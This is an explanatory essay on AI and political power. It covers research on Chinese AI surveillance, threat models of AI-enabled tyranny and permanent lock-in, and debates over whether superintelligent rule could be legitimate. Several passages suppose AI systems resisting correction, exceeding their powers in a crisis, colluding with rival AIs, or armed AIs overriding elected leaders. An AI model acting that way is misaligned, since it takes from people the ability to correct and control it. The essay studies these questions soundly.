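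Zero Trust shows that subordinates can resist monitoring while a ruler still needs them. They run the databases, and the chance to profit from corruption may be part of what keeps them loyal. But the trial was small and mostly in poor, remote areas, and Beijing might override resistance to a system it considered vital. Officials would also lose their bargaining power if AI replaced them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

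The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control the public also comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with almost 3 million government contracts, including about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

When a prefecture, an area roughly the size of a city and its surroundings, had 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, for unrest that was partly predictable from the weather. Agencies in places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras.

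It was harder to find out whether the AI reduced unrest. Officials bought it where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers used the weather again to get around this. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather make a local protest more likely. In prefectures whose police had bought more AI, the same weather led to less unrest than it did in other prefectures. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than some other feature of the places that buy AI.

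Agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer police officers, and more of those they did hire had skilled desk jobs. This is early evidence that AI can replace some of the people a regime relies on, as well as watch them.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract from an agency in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 10 more software products (48.6% more), some of them for commercial customers. Companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Dictatorships have often discouraged innovation because inventors fear that the state will seize their property. Here the state funded new technology because it feared protests, and the technology then helped it prevent them.

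The study by Beraja and colleagues covers one technology in one country, before current AI models. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Even with fewer street protests, a ruler's own generals could still overthrow him. Dictatorships in general have become more durable, with the typical one lasting about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but nearly 25 years since then, according to research that Democracy Digest cites. Digital technology may have contributed, but the end of the Cold War also changed how foreign powers treated dictators, so the timing is weak evidence that technology was the cause.

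### What autocrats' AI gets wrong

Predictions about which side a technology will favour have often been wrong. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* discusses the Arab Spring, when social media seemed likely to bring down dictators by letting anyone publish information. It helped protesters organise but did not bring lasting democracy. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* warns against the opposite mistake of assuming autocracies simply benefit from AI.

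One problem for them is that every system for predicting dissent makes mistakes. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explains that a regime has to choose between missing more opponents and accusing more innocent people. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 serious opponents. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 900 opponents and accuse about 100,000 innocent people, some of whom may become opponents as a result. If the system required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, it might accuse only 1,000 innocent people but miss half of the opponents. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, but the regime would still have to choose between them.

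Someone also has to act on the predictions. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that an autocrat still relies on people to use force, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance had not deterred the protesters, but it later helped police trace some of them through their phones and punish them.

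Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so their messages contain less information about who is unhappy and why. Using data on censorship in China, Yang found that as repression increased, AI became less accurate at identifying what to censor. A regime can add data from freer countries, but it will learn less about its own citizens from that data.

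Besides tracking protests, rulers need credible information about what both the elite and the public want, as Talgatova notes in *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026). In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can instead strengthen a regime's "own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline Of Western Civilization, Optimized*). If a ministry trains a model on official newspapers and then asks it whether farmers like the government's policies, the model may repeat the newspapers' claims.

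A superintelligence could probably work out much of the truth from what people buy, where they travel and whom they avoid. But the ruler would still have to let it tell him that his favourite policy had failed, and it could not do that if it had been trained never to contradict the official ideology.

Gunitsky and Schneier also emphasise the autocrat's dependence on engineers. They compare the engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. The people who maintain a surveillance system can decide which threats the ruler sees, and he may know too little about the technology to notice. Russia's treatment of its IT workers suggests that governments recognise how much they need such people. After many left in 2022, the government offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and exempted them from conscription.

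Most autocracies can't build the best AI and have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre that OpenAI is helping to build in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order. A ruler whose police relied on such a model would depend on the US government for access to it.

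Most of these weaknesses would shrink as AI improved. Superintelligent AI could need fewer engineers, make fewer false accusations and direct robots that never disobeyed. But an autocrat would still have to control the AI itself. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology. An autocrat who had replaced his army and police with AI would have nobody to defend him if the AI turned out to be misaligned.

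### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei thinks these weaknesses might not be enough to save people from AI-enabled tyranny. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a country or company that controls what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An autocracy with such AI could read the world's electronic messages, find dissent before it spread and tailor propaganda to each person. It could also command huge numbers of armed drones, which would not refuse orders to fire the way soldiers sometimes do.

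IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reports that Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI and already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. He adds that ordinary Chinese people would probably suffer the most.

He also thinks that democratic governments could turn AI on their own citizens if existing safeguards weakened. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his rule is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would forbid everyone from using mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, mentions tools already under development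 to help the US immigration agency ICE find people to deport.

Amodei then turns to AI companies, though he admits this is awkward for the head of one. They own the data centres, know the most about how to use the models and talk to millions of users every day, so they could try to influence those users. He wants the public to watch how the companies are governed.

Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as an advertisement for Anthropic, which presents itself as the company that worries openly about a race it is helping to lead. That is a fair reason to look for what the essay leaves out, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and the essay's warning about companies goes against Anthropic's interests. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thinks the essay's remedies are more valuable than its warnings.

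Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, including for defence. But the drones and intelligence systems that would deter China are the same kind of tools that Forethought fears a president could use at home. Amodei recognises the danger and wants strict limits on their use, but a government under threat would decide how strictly to apply those limits to itself.

### Could such a regime last for ever?

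Lock-in means that a regime or set of values can no longer be changed from within. No government has achieved it for long. Rulers die, their heirs quarrel or have different ideas, officials reinterpret the founders' instructions, and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make it technically possible to prevent all of these. They conclude that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

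The first requirement is to preserve the goals exactly, which digital storage makes easy. Suppose a description of the goals takes up 125 terabytes, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing accidentally each year. A single copy would pick up about a billion errors a year. If nine copies corrected each other by majority vote once a year, the chance of any lasting error in a million years would be about one in eight million, as long as the errors were independent.

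People often find new meanings in old constitutions, so an exact text isn't enough to preserve a regime's original goals. The regime could also store a mind that understands what the text was supposed to mean. This might be an AI or, if it ever became possible, a detailed computer simulation of the founder's brain. Officials could consult a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. Other copies could check whether the AI systems doing the regime's daily work had drifted from those goals, and the regime could restore any that had.

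This would also end succession crises. A human dictator has to choose an heir, who may become a rival while the dictator is alive or abandon his policies after he dies. In 1956, three years after Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to the party he had led. An AI ruler would not grow old, and its replacement could be an exact copy.

Finnveden and his co-authors are mainly arguing about what is possible, and their conclusion depends on several assumptions. People must know how to align AI well enough that it keeps pursuing the same goals in situations nobody foresaw. The regime must also be strong enough to defeat every outside threat. In practice, this means it has no serious rivals anywhere, like Bostrom's singleton and unlike one dictatorship among many. Finally, someone with that much power must want the regime to be permanent.

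Copying an AI overseer guards against errors less reliably than copying a file. Nine hard drives in different cities will rarely fail in the same way, but nine copies of one AI could all accept the same bad argument or have the same flaw in their training, in which case a majority vote among them would preserve the mistake.

To keep power for ever, a regime would also need a very low risk of falling each year. A regime that lasts 25 years on average has about a 4% chance of falling each year. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need to reduce that to 0.07%, and for a million years, to less than one in a million. A tyranny that used AI to keep power could do terrible harm without lasting nearly that long. If it lasted 300 years, most people born under it would live their whole lives under it.

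A ruler who wanted his goals to outlast him would also have to decide whether anyone could correct the AI. If he kept that power for himself and his heirs, the regime would not be fully locked in, because a rebel who captured their passwords could change it. If he gave the power up, nobody, including him, could fix a mistake in the goals or change them later.

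## Would rule by a superintelligence be legitimate if it governed well?

A superintelligence that governed well would be harder to judge than a tyranny that used AI to stay in power for centuries, which would be easy to condemn. Suppose a superintelligence has the power to set a country's taxes, and it replaces the tax code with a formula that uses thousands of facts about each household and business and changes every week. Ten years later the poverty rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, and hospitals and schools have more money than before. But nobody can follow the formula, including the country's best economists. A baker who pays $9,000 in tax can't find out why the baker across the street, who makes the same profit, pays $7,000.

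Legitimacy is the right to rule. If a superintelligence has that right and taxes a baker, she has a duty to pay because it set the tax. If it doesn't, she may still have good reasons to pay, such as avoiding a fine or supporting hospitals, but she would have the same reasons to pay a gang that funded hospitals and fined people who refused.

### Guardianship

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a state to a ship whose sailors know nothing about navigation, fight over the helm and ignore the one person who can steer by the stars. He concluded that philosophers should rule, without property or families of their own, so that they would have no interests apart from the city's. Philosophical Eggs' *Two Visions of Political Wisdom from Plato* contrasts this with the *Protagoras*, another of his dialogues. The Athenian assembly took advice about ships only from shipbuilders, but it let a cobbler speak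 about policy. The sophist Protagoras explains that Zeus gave everyone a share of justice, because cities couldn't exist if only a few had it. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) notes that nobody has put Plato's scheme into practice, but compares it to Communist central planning.

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the best qualified "guardianship". In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he explains that guardians would have to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and reliably want to. He later argued in *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) that no group of people could meet this standard. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko reduces Dahl's case to three claims and disputes them all: that ordinary people know as much about moral questions as any elite, that no elite would act on its knowledge unless the people controlled it, and that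 only the people can decide who belongs to the elite.

A superintelligence would know more than people do about how to achieve things, but it is less clear that it would know more about what is good. It could find contradictions in people's moral views, but, like an economic planner, it would still need someone to decide how much each person's gains and losses should count. It might lack the motives that corrupt human guardians, since it would have no relatives to favor or personal wealth to build. However, its developers would have to align it with the public good, and the public would have to be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

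Dahl's claim about choosing the elite holds up best. Citizens could rank forecasters by how often their forecasts came true, but they have no similar test for moral judgement. A company that certified its own model as wise would in effect be choosing the government. Dahl also thought that people learn to act responsibly by governing themselves, and even a perfect guardian would take away that practice.

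### Competence and good results

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan divides citizens into hobbits, who ignore politics, hooligans, who follow it like football fans, and vulcans, who weigh the evidence calmly. He thinks most people are hobbits or hooligans, and he favours epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. A country might, for example, give extra votes to people who pass a test. Brennan argues that laws chosen by ignorant voters should not be enforced, just as a verdict should not be enforced if the jurors ignored the evidence.

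Rost describes a superintelligent ruler as the epistocratic argument taken to its logical extreme. The jury analogy doesn't support going that far, because jurors have to be competent but needn't be the best in the world. Likewise, a parliament that can run a tax code is still competent when a better designer of tax codes appears. An argument for giving the AI control of taxes also requires the claim that the best available ruler should rule.

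Instrumentalists can argue that such rule would be legitimate, because they think a government gets its authority from the good it does and that voting is only a means to good government. In the example, they can point to the 4 million people who would be poor under the old tax code. Anyone who wanted to bring that code back because citizens could understand it would have to justify that poverty to them. LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* warns that defending democracy by its results can backfire if experts do better, so democrats who rely on that defence are especially vulnerable to the instrumentalist argument.

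One reply is that better decisions don't always produce better results. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that the available options may depend on who is choosing. If a baker reports her income honestly to a parliament she elected but hides it from an AI, the parliament's second-best tax may raise more than the AI's best one.

Rost calls instrumentalism the strongest case for government by AI, but he finds a regress in it. Citizens need some way to tell whether the AI is governing well, and a measure such as the poverty rate can stop tracking what they care about. For example, the AI might reduce poverty by steering people out of insecure trades they loved and into dull jobs that paid just over the poverty line. Somebody would have to notice the problem with the measure, and the AI might be the only one that understood enough to do so. Citizens could then have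 no good grounds for believing that the AI governed well, even if the results were excellent.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a narrower account, which he called the service conception of authority. An authority is legitimate for someone if following its instructions, rather than her own judgement, helps her do better at what she already has reason to do. The baker has reason to pay a fair share towards hospitals and roads, but she can't work out what her share is. If the AI can, it has authority over her tax bill whether or not she understands the formula. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so the AI would have no right to choose her husband, even if it would choose better than she would.

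On Rost's reading of Raz, the baker must still be able to judge the AI's record for herself. To do that, she would have to compare the country after ten years with what it would have been like under the old taxes, which nobody can observe. The AI could also predict and influence the figures people would judge it by. Rost still considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, though he thinks it becomes harder as the gap in ability grows.

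In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Daniel Viehoff argues that obeying an expert helps only if people can identify the expert's instructions more reliably than they could act on the relevant reasons on their own. People with different values may also have reason to follow different experts. A socialist and a libertarian might each do well to follow an AI that shared their idea of a fair tax, but the country needs one tax code.

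### What makes the expert boss?

The baker could believe the AI without having to obey it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition on which A is an epistemic authority for B if B correctly believes that A knows more about a subject, at a particular time and for a particular purpose. The baker might treat the AI as this kind of authority on how a tax affects jobs, just as she defers to a doctor about her knee, but the doctor still can't operate without her consent.

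The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some democrats avoid the fallacy by denying that political questions have right answers, but the paper grants that they do and that some people know the answers better than others.

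Estlund thinks that a claim to authority has to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, but not necessarily to unreasonable ones. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that giving extra power to economists or college graduates fails this test, because a reasonable person could doubt that they would rule better. A superintelligence might forecast so well that it became unreasonable to doubt its skill, but people could still reasonably doubt its values, which would come from training that a company designed.

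The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. He thinks majority rule is easier to justify because it doesn't rank some citizens above others. His critics answer that reasonable people can doubt majority rule too, so his test might leave no legitimate government.

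Caplan quotes Brennan's own reply in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan claims only that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to power. This answers Estlund's charge, but it doesn't give a superintelligence a claim to rule.

Children are a harder case for Estlund, who accepts that interference can be justified when a person is bad enough at some kind of decision and somebody else is good enough at preventing serious mistakes. A superintelligence might claim the same authority over adults that parents have over a toddler, but parents have that authority because a toddler can't cross a road safely, not because they are cleverer. Adults who could run a tax system before the AI arrived can still run one. The comparison is stronger for problems that people handle very badly, such as preparing for pandemics.

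### Reasons, equality and control

Several other objections hold even if the AI's decisions are excellent. John Rawls, as Rost summarises him, thought that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and that rulers must give reasons every citizen can assess. But he applied this demand mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he gave much tax legislation as an example of what it doesn't cover. So even though the baker can't follow the full explanation of her tax bill, Parliament might defend the AI's role in public by pointing to the fall in poverty, and leave the details to the AI. That defence would be reasonable for a small tax on petrol, but it is much less convincing for a formula that determines how a whole country shares its income.

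Rost distinguishes this from Jürgen Habermas's demand that laws come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A formula the baker understood perfectly would still fail Habermas's test if citizens had never debated it.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can see. The AI may have an excellent reason for charging the two bakers different amounts, but the difference looks like favouritism to the one who pays more. The AI could publish figures proving that no region or ethnic group pays more than its share. These would be useful, but she still couldn't tell from them why the bakery across the street pays less.

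Governing well would not be enough to meet Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination. In his view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. An AI would dominate a citizen in the same way if it could triple her taxes and nobody could stop it. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens when they share control over it equally, so the AI's legitimacy would depend largely on whether parliament could really repeal its tax formula. If parliament could, the AI would be like a very clever civil service. If nobody remembered how to run the old tax system and repeal would close the hospitals, parliament would have the legal power to repeal the formula but could not realistically use it.

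Fiduciary theory is more favourable to rule by an AI because it treats a government as a trustee, who doesn't need the beneficiaries' consent but must act in their interests and be removable. The baker could accept an AI trustee on these terms, but she or a court would have to be able to tell when it had failed to act in her interests.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who could be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considers superintelligent. It also argues that citizens who defer blindly lose self-respect, because they stop seeing themselves as people whose own claims count. The paper would still let AI summarise public opinion, as long as the summary wasn't binding.

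### Could a crowd outperform it?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by its results. She argues that large, varied groups can make better decisions than a few experts because people who think differently make different mistakes. One mathematical result behind this argument concerns a group whose guess is the average of its members' guesses:

(group's error)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of members' guesses

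Suppose a new tax will raise $50 billion, and three people guess $30 billion, $45 billion and $72 billion. Their average guess is $49 billion, which is wrong by only $1 billion, even though two of the three are wrong by at least $20 billion. The group's squared error is the average of the individual squared errors, 303, minus the variance of the guesses, 302, which is 1.

The equation guarantees that the group does at least as well as its average member, but a superintelligence that guessed $50.5 billion would still beat the group. It could also run thousands of copies of itself that approached the problem in different ways. Rost notes that Landemore assumes people who share the same basic way of thinking, and that her argument may not apply to a different kind of mind. The argument does give the AI a reason to consult the baker about her trade, but not to give her a vote.

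In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg objects that such defences of democracy rest largely on analogies and formal results. He prefers to defend democracy on the grounds that it spreads power and makes it harder for any one group to capture the state. That argument gets stronger if a group could capture a superintelligence.

### Rost's six tests

Rost thinks that the theories of Rawls, Pettit and Raz all assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Citizens need it to follow a justification (Rawls), recognise arbitrary interference (Pettit) or judge an authority's record (Raz). He thinks nobody has had to state this assumption because it has always been true. In April 2026 he published a framework for testing what happens when it doesn't hold.

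He chose a case that is fairly favourable to AI, which he calls bounded superintelligent authority. It has five conditions:

1. The AI is far more capable than any person or human institution in many areas of government, and it has a defined role in a system with several levels of government.
2. The constitution limits it to a particular task.
3. National, regional and local governments keep every power they haven't explicitly given it.
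4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its authority ends unless people renew it at regular intervals.

The tax AI would qualify if it controlled only taxes, if parliament could suspend it, and if its mandate came up for renewal every five years. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, treats each as necessary, and compares the AI with existing institutions that voters don't directly control.

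| Test | Existing example | What restrains it | Bounded superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it have a defensible right to its role? | COMPAS scores in sentencing | Judges can reach their own view | Fails and needs new theory |
| Accountability: does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Published minutes, hearings and appointments | Fails, but technical progress might help |
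| Corrigibility: can people correct or stop it? | Roman dictators | Six-month terms and social pressure | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination: can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | National governments, parliament and courts | Fails and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | EU laws that national parliaments can challenge | A formal review | Fails, but better design might help |
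| Resilience: can the system cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Several layers of regulators | Fails, but better design might help |

Central banks are the closest comparison. A parliament can see whether inflation is near the target, question the governor with help from its own economists, and appoint someone else when her term ends. With the tax AI, parliament would see the poverty rate but couldn't tell how much the formula had contributed to it, couldn't assess the AI's testimony, and would have no other candidates for the job.

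Corrigibility would be difficult for a different reason. In 458 BC the Roman dictator Cincinnatus won a war in sixteen days and resigned immediately, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't. A superintelligence would accept correction if it valued doing so, but making it value correction is part of the alignment problem. It would also accept correction if its design made resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. An AI too weak to resist wouldn't be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open that an AI might choose to accept correction because it could govern better if people trusted it.

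Even an obedient AI would tend to gain power. Parliament might be so pleased with how the AI ran the tax system that it voted to hand over pensions too. In a banking crisis the AI might exceed its powers, and parliament might approve afterwards because the rescue had worked. Taxes also affect housing, health and employment, so nobody could say exactly where tax policy ends. Rost suggests strict constitutional limits, crisis plans written in advance, and independent judges to settle disputes about the AI's powers.

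Existing limits of this kind are weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on collective action, such as strikes, and their objections were enough to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because national governments didn't support it, not because the parliaments were right.

Rost concludes that the AI fails four tests for structural reasons, so the failures would persist however people built it. Better institutions might limit its scope and reduce the damage if it broke down, but he thinks they could not repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. Existing theory doesn't explain how to justify a decision to people who can't understand the justification, or how they could contest a power that outperforms them at everything, including argument.

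Rost took most of his tests from democratic and republican theory, so an inscrutable ruler might seem bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which wouldn't happen if he had rigged the tests. This reply is only partly convincing because humans built and ran all those institutions, so their results don't test the assumption about similar minds. An instrumentalist could also deny that failing a single test disqualifies a government, especially as Rost admits that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. His framework is more useful for identifying what people would lose under such an AI than for proving that the loss could never be worthwhile.

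### Why can't people follow it?

The reasoning behind the tax formula might be opaque, meaning people can't see it, as with COMPAS. Disclosure laws or better tools for reading models could solve that. Or the reasoning might be incomprehensible, meaning people could see all of it and still not follow it. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because they both think in broadly the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

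That expectation may be too pessimistic, because finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 and 97 do. A superintelligence might similarly search billions of tax codes and propose the best one that fits on ten pages.

The shorter code would probably do less good. If it reduced poverty to 5% instead of 4%, half a million more people would be poor, but everyone could understand their taxes. Parliament could at least debate whether that was worth it. The loss may sometimes be small, since the players in Koster and colleagues' later experiment preferred a simple rule based on an AI's strategy to the AI itself. Rost accepts that the failure of legitimacy might be solvable if opacity turned out to be the only problem. But people would still be unable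 to check some of the AI's reasons, such as a forecast of how a tax will affect families in forty years.

Incomprehensible reasoning would also weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank can be obscure about its models and still have to explain itself to parliament, which can replace its leaders if the explanations are poor. Suppose a parliament, a court and a statistics office each miss one serious error in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time. But if they miss errors because none of them can understand the AI's reasoning, all three could miss the same one in five. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together in this way because each depends on someone being able to judge the AI independently.

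### Simpler AIs, trials and rivals

Simpler AIs could restore some of this ability. People could check an AI slightly more capable than themselves. That AI would check a more capable one, and so on up to the tax AI. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models. But if each of five links is reliable 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chain is reliable only 77% of the time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) warns that language models used as judges are fragile and prone to bias. A chain of AIs could still find specific mistakes, such as charging bakers twice for the same flour. It would do less to satisfy Rawls, because the baker could understand the explanation only by trusting another machine.

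Citizens could instead judge the AI by its results, if they planned for this from the start. The country might use a lottery to choose 50 of its 100 districts for the new formula and keep the old code in the others for five years. Comparing poverty in the two groups would show roughly what the formula had done, even if nobody understood how it worked, as was true of aspirin for about the first 70 years that doctors prescribed it.

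Such a trial would be limited because businesses might move between districts, some effects would take decades to appear, and no comparison would be possible once the AI set taxes everywhere. Rost suggests restricting an AI to areas where people can judge outcomes. That would be a sensible rule, and citizens would still choose which outcomes mattered.

Rost acknowledges that several competing AIs might also change his analysis. Suppose three systems from different developers had to agree on every change to the formula. The tax system could then keep working if one failed, and each might report the others' mistakes. Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need something like this. But the baker couldn't understand any of the three, and they might miss the same problems or make deals with each other. In Pettit's terms, she would have three masters instead of one, and their rivalry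 would make her freer only if it helped her or her parliament overrule them.

### Would people accept it?

The legal scholar Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. People can believe this of a government that has no right to rule, but their belief is easier to measure than the right itself.

A sizeable minority of people think AI might do better than politicians. In January 2019, Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians to guide decisions about governing their country, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed about 1,000 people at a time in dozens of countries. In 2025, about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives,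 according to Agnew. The project's annual review gives 58% for a comparison with local elected representatives but doesn't explain the difference, so the higher figure deserves less weight.

In the latest round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which covered 1,103 people from 69 countries, 65.8% thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Many participants seem to share Estlund's view that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to rule. The sample isn't representative, however, because the project recruited people online and 67% were under 35. Some people do take the instrumentalist view that better results justify authority.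 In 2025, 28% of participants thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

More Americans accept a role for AI in administering government than in deciding how to govern. In a representative Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 60% opposed AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). But 70% thought it should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025).

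British evidence is similar. In three studies, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people wanted AI to advise human decision-makers, with considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 finding that more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,201 people in Britain read about hypothetical government uses of AI. Reading about gains in efficiency increased their trust in government but also made them feel that people were losing control over important decisions. Reading about the risks reduced both their trust and their sense of control. People may therefore trust an AI that governs well without feeling that they govern themselves.

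These attitudes could change. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after thinking about decisions made by AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found in three rounds in 2025 that people trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them. If people came to want a chatbot as their ruler, they might be giving power to a company they distrust.

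The tax AI might have persuaded citizens to support it, so even 90% support wouldn't prove it had a right to rule. Their support would still matter, since people obey more willingly when they think a government is acting rightfully. Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if the public didn't recognise its authority. He recommends making rules through institutions people already accept, giving reasons they can understand, and letting them appeal. The baker might then pay willingly, but if no appeal could change her bill, she would feel that she had a say when she didn't.

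## Should people hand government to an aligned AI?

Some writers and researchers think people should accept rule by an AI if they can be confident that it is good and will stay good. Critics and supporters call this view "handoverism", and the blogger Scott Alexander defended it in October 2026. He distinguishes it from successionism, which he considers very bad. Successionists believe AIs should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if people suffer or die as a result. Handoverists put human interests first but think AIs in control might serve those interests best. The AIs would have to be aligned with the people they governed, not just with the company that built them.

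Alexander sees the state as a service provider that supplies public order, redistribution and a way for people to coordinate, so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city would use them, and he thinks the same should go for legislators. But a city can cancel a rubbish contract, so his comparison is a good argument for using AI wherever people can still dismiss it, and a weaker one for giving up that power.

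In *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) offers five proposals, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In Parliament of Angels, each citizen has an AI delegate that votes on her behalf. Night Watchman shares its name with the "night-watchman state", political philosophers' term for a government that only protects people and their property.

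### Soldiers loyal to democracy

Kemalist AI is a response to the danger of AI-enabled coups. Alexander thinks spreading ownership of AI widely wouldn't solve the problem, because armed AIs would still have to take orders from someone.

If that person is the president, he can stage a coup at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an order, they can stage one together and divide the rewards. Alexander also considers requiring 51% of voters to approve every order with private cryptographic keys, but doubts that anyone would build such a system. Based on 2024 turnout, about 80 million Americans would have to sign each order, which might take too long in an attack by intercontinental missiles, which arrive in about half an hour.

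Alexander would therefore align the armed AIs with democracy rather than with any person or group. They would refuse to help a coup for the same reason many human soldiers would. He accepts that this is already a kind of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on what its AIs believed in. Governments depend on their soldiers' beliefs today, but he thinks the new arrangement would be more final.

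The word "Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, whose army long saw itself as the republic's guardian. Turkey's history is not reassuring, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. After the first coup, the new regime hanged Prime Minister Adnan Menderes. During the second, the generals cited a law that gave them the duty to protect the republic.

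AI soldiers trained to protect democracy in general would have to decide what it requires. If a president postponed an election because of an epidemic and the supreme court allowed it by five votes to four, they might side with the dissenting judges and remove him. A narrower rule would be safer. For example, they might refuse orders only if told to attack lawmakers, stop a court from sitting or serve a president whose term had ended. A clever president could find ways around such a list, but the AIs would have fewer excuses to seize power themselves.

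This is the most modest of the five proposals, because people would still make all the laws. It is also the hardest to avoid, since any country that deploys armed AIs must decide whose orders the AIs will follow.

### From President Claude to "God"

Alexander then imagines that the soldiers are honest and fair, but politicians win elections with AI-written propaganda and give the country's wealth to their friends. Voters might wonder why the honest AIs shouldn't govern instead. The US constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old, so an AI could run only after an amendment, which 38 states would have to approve.

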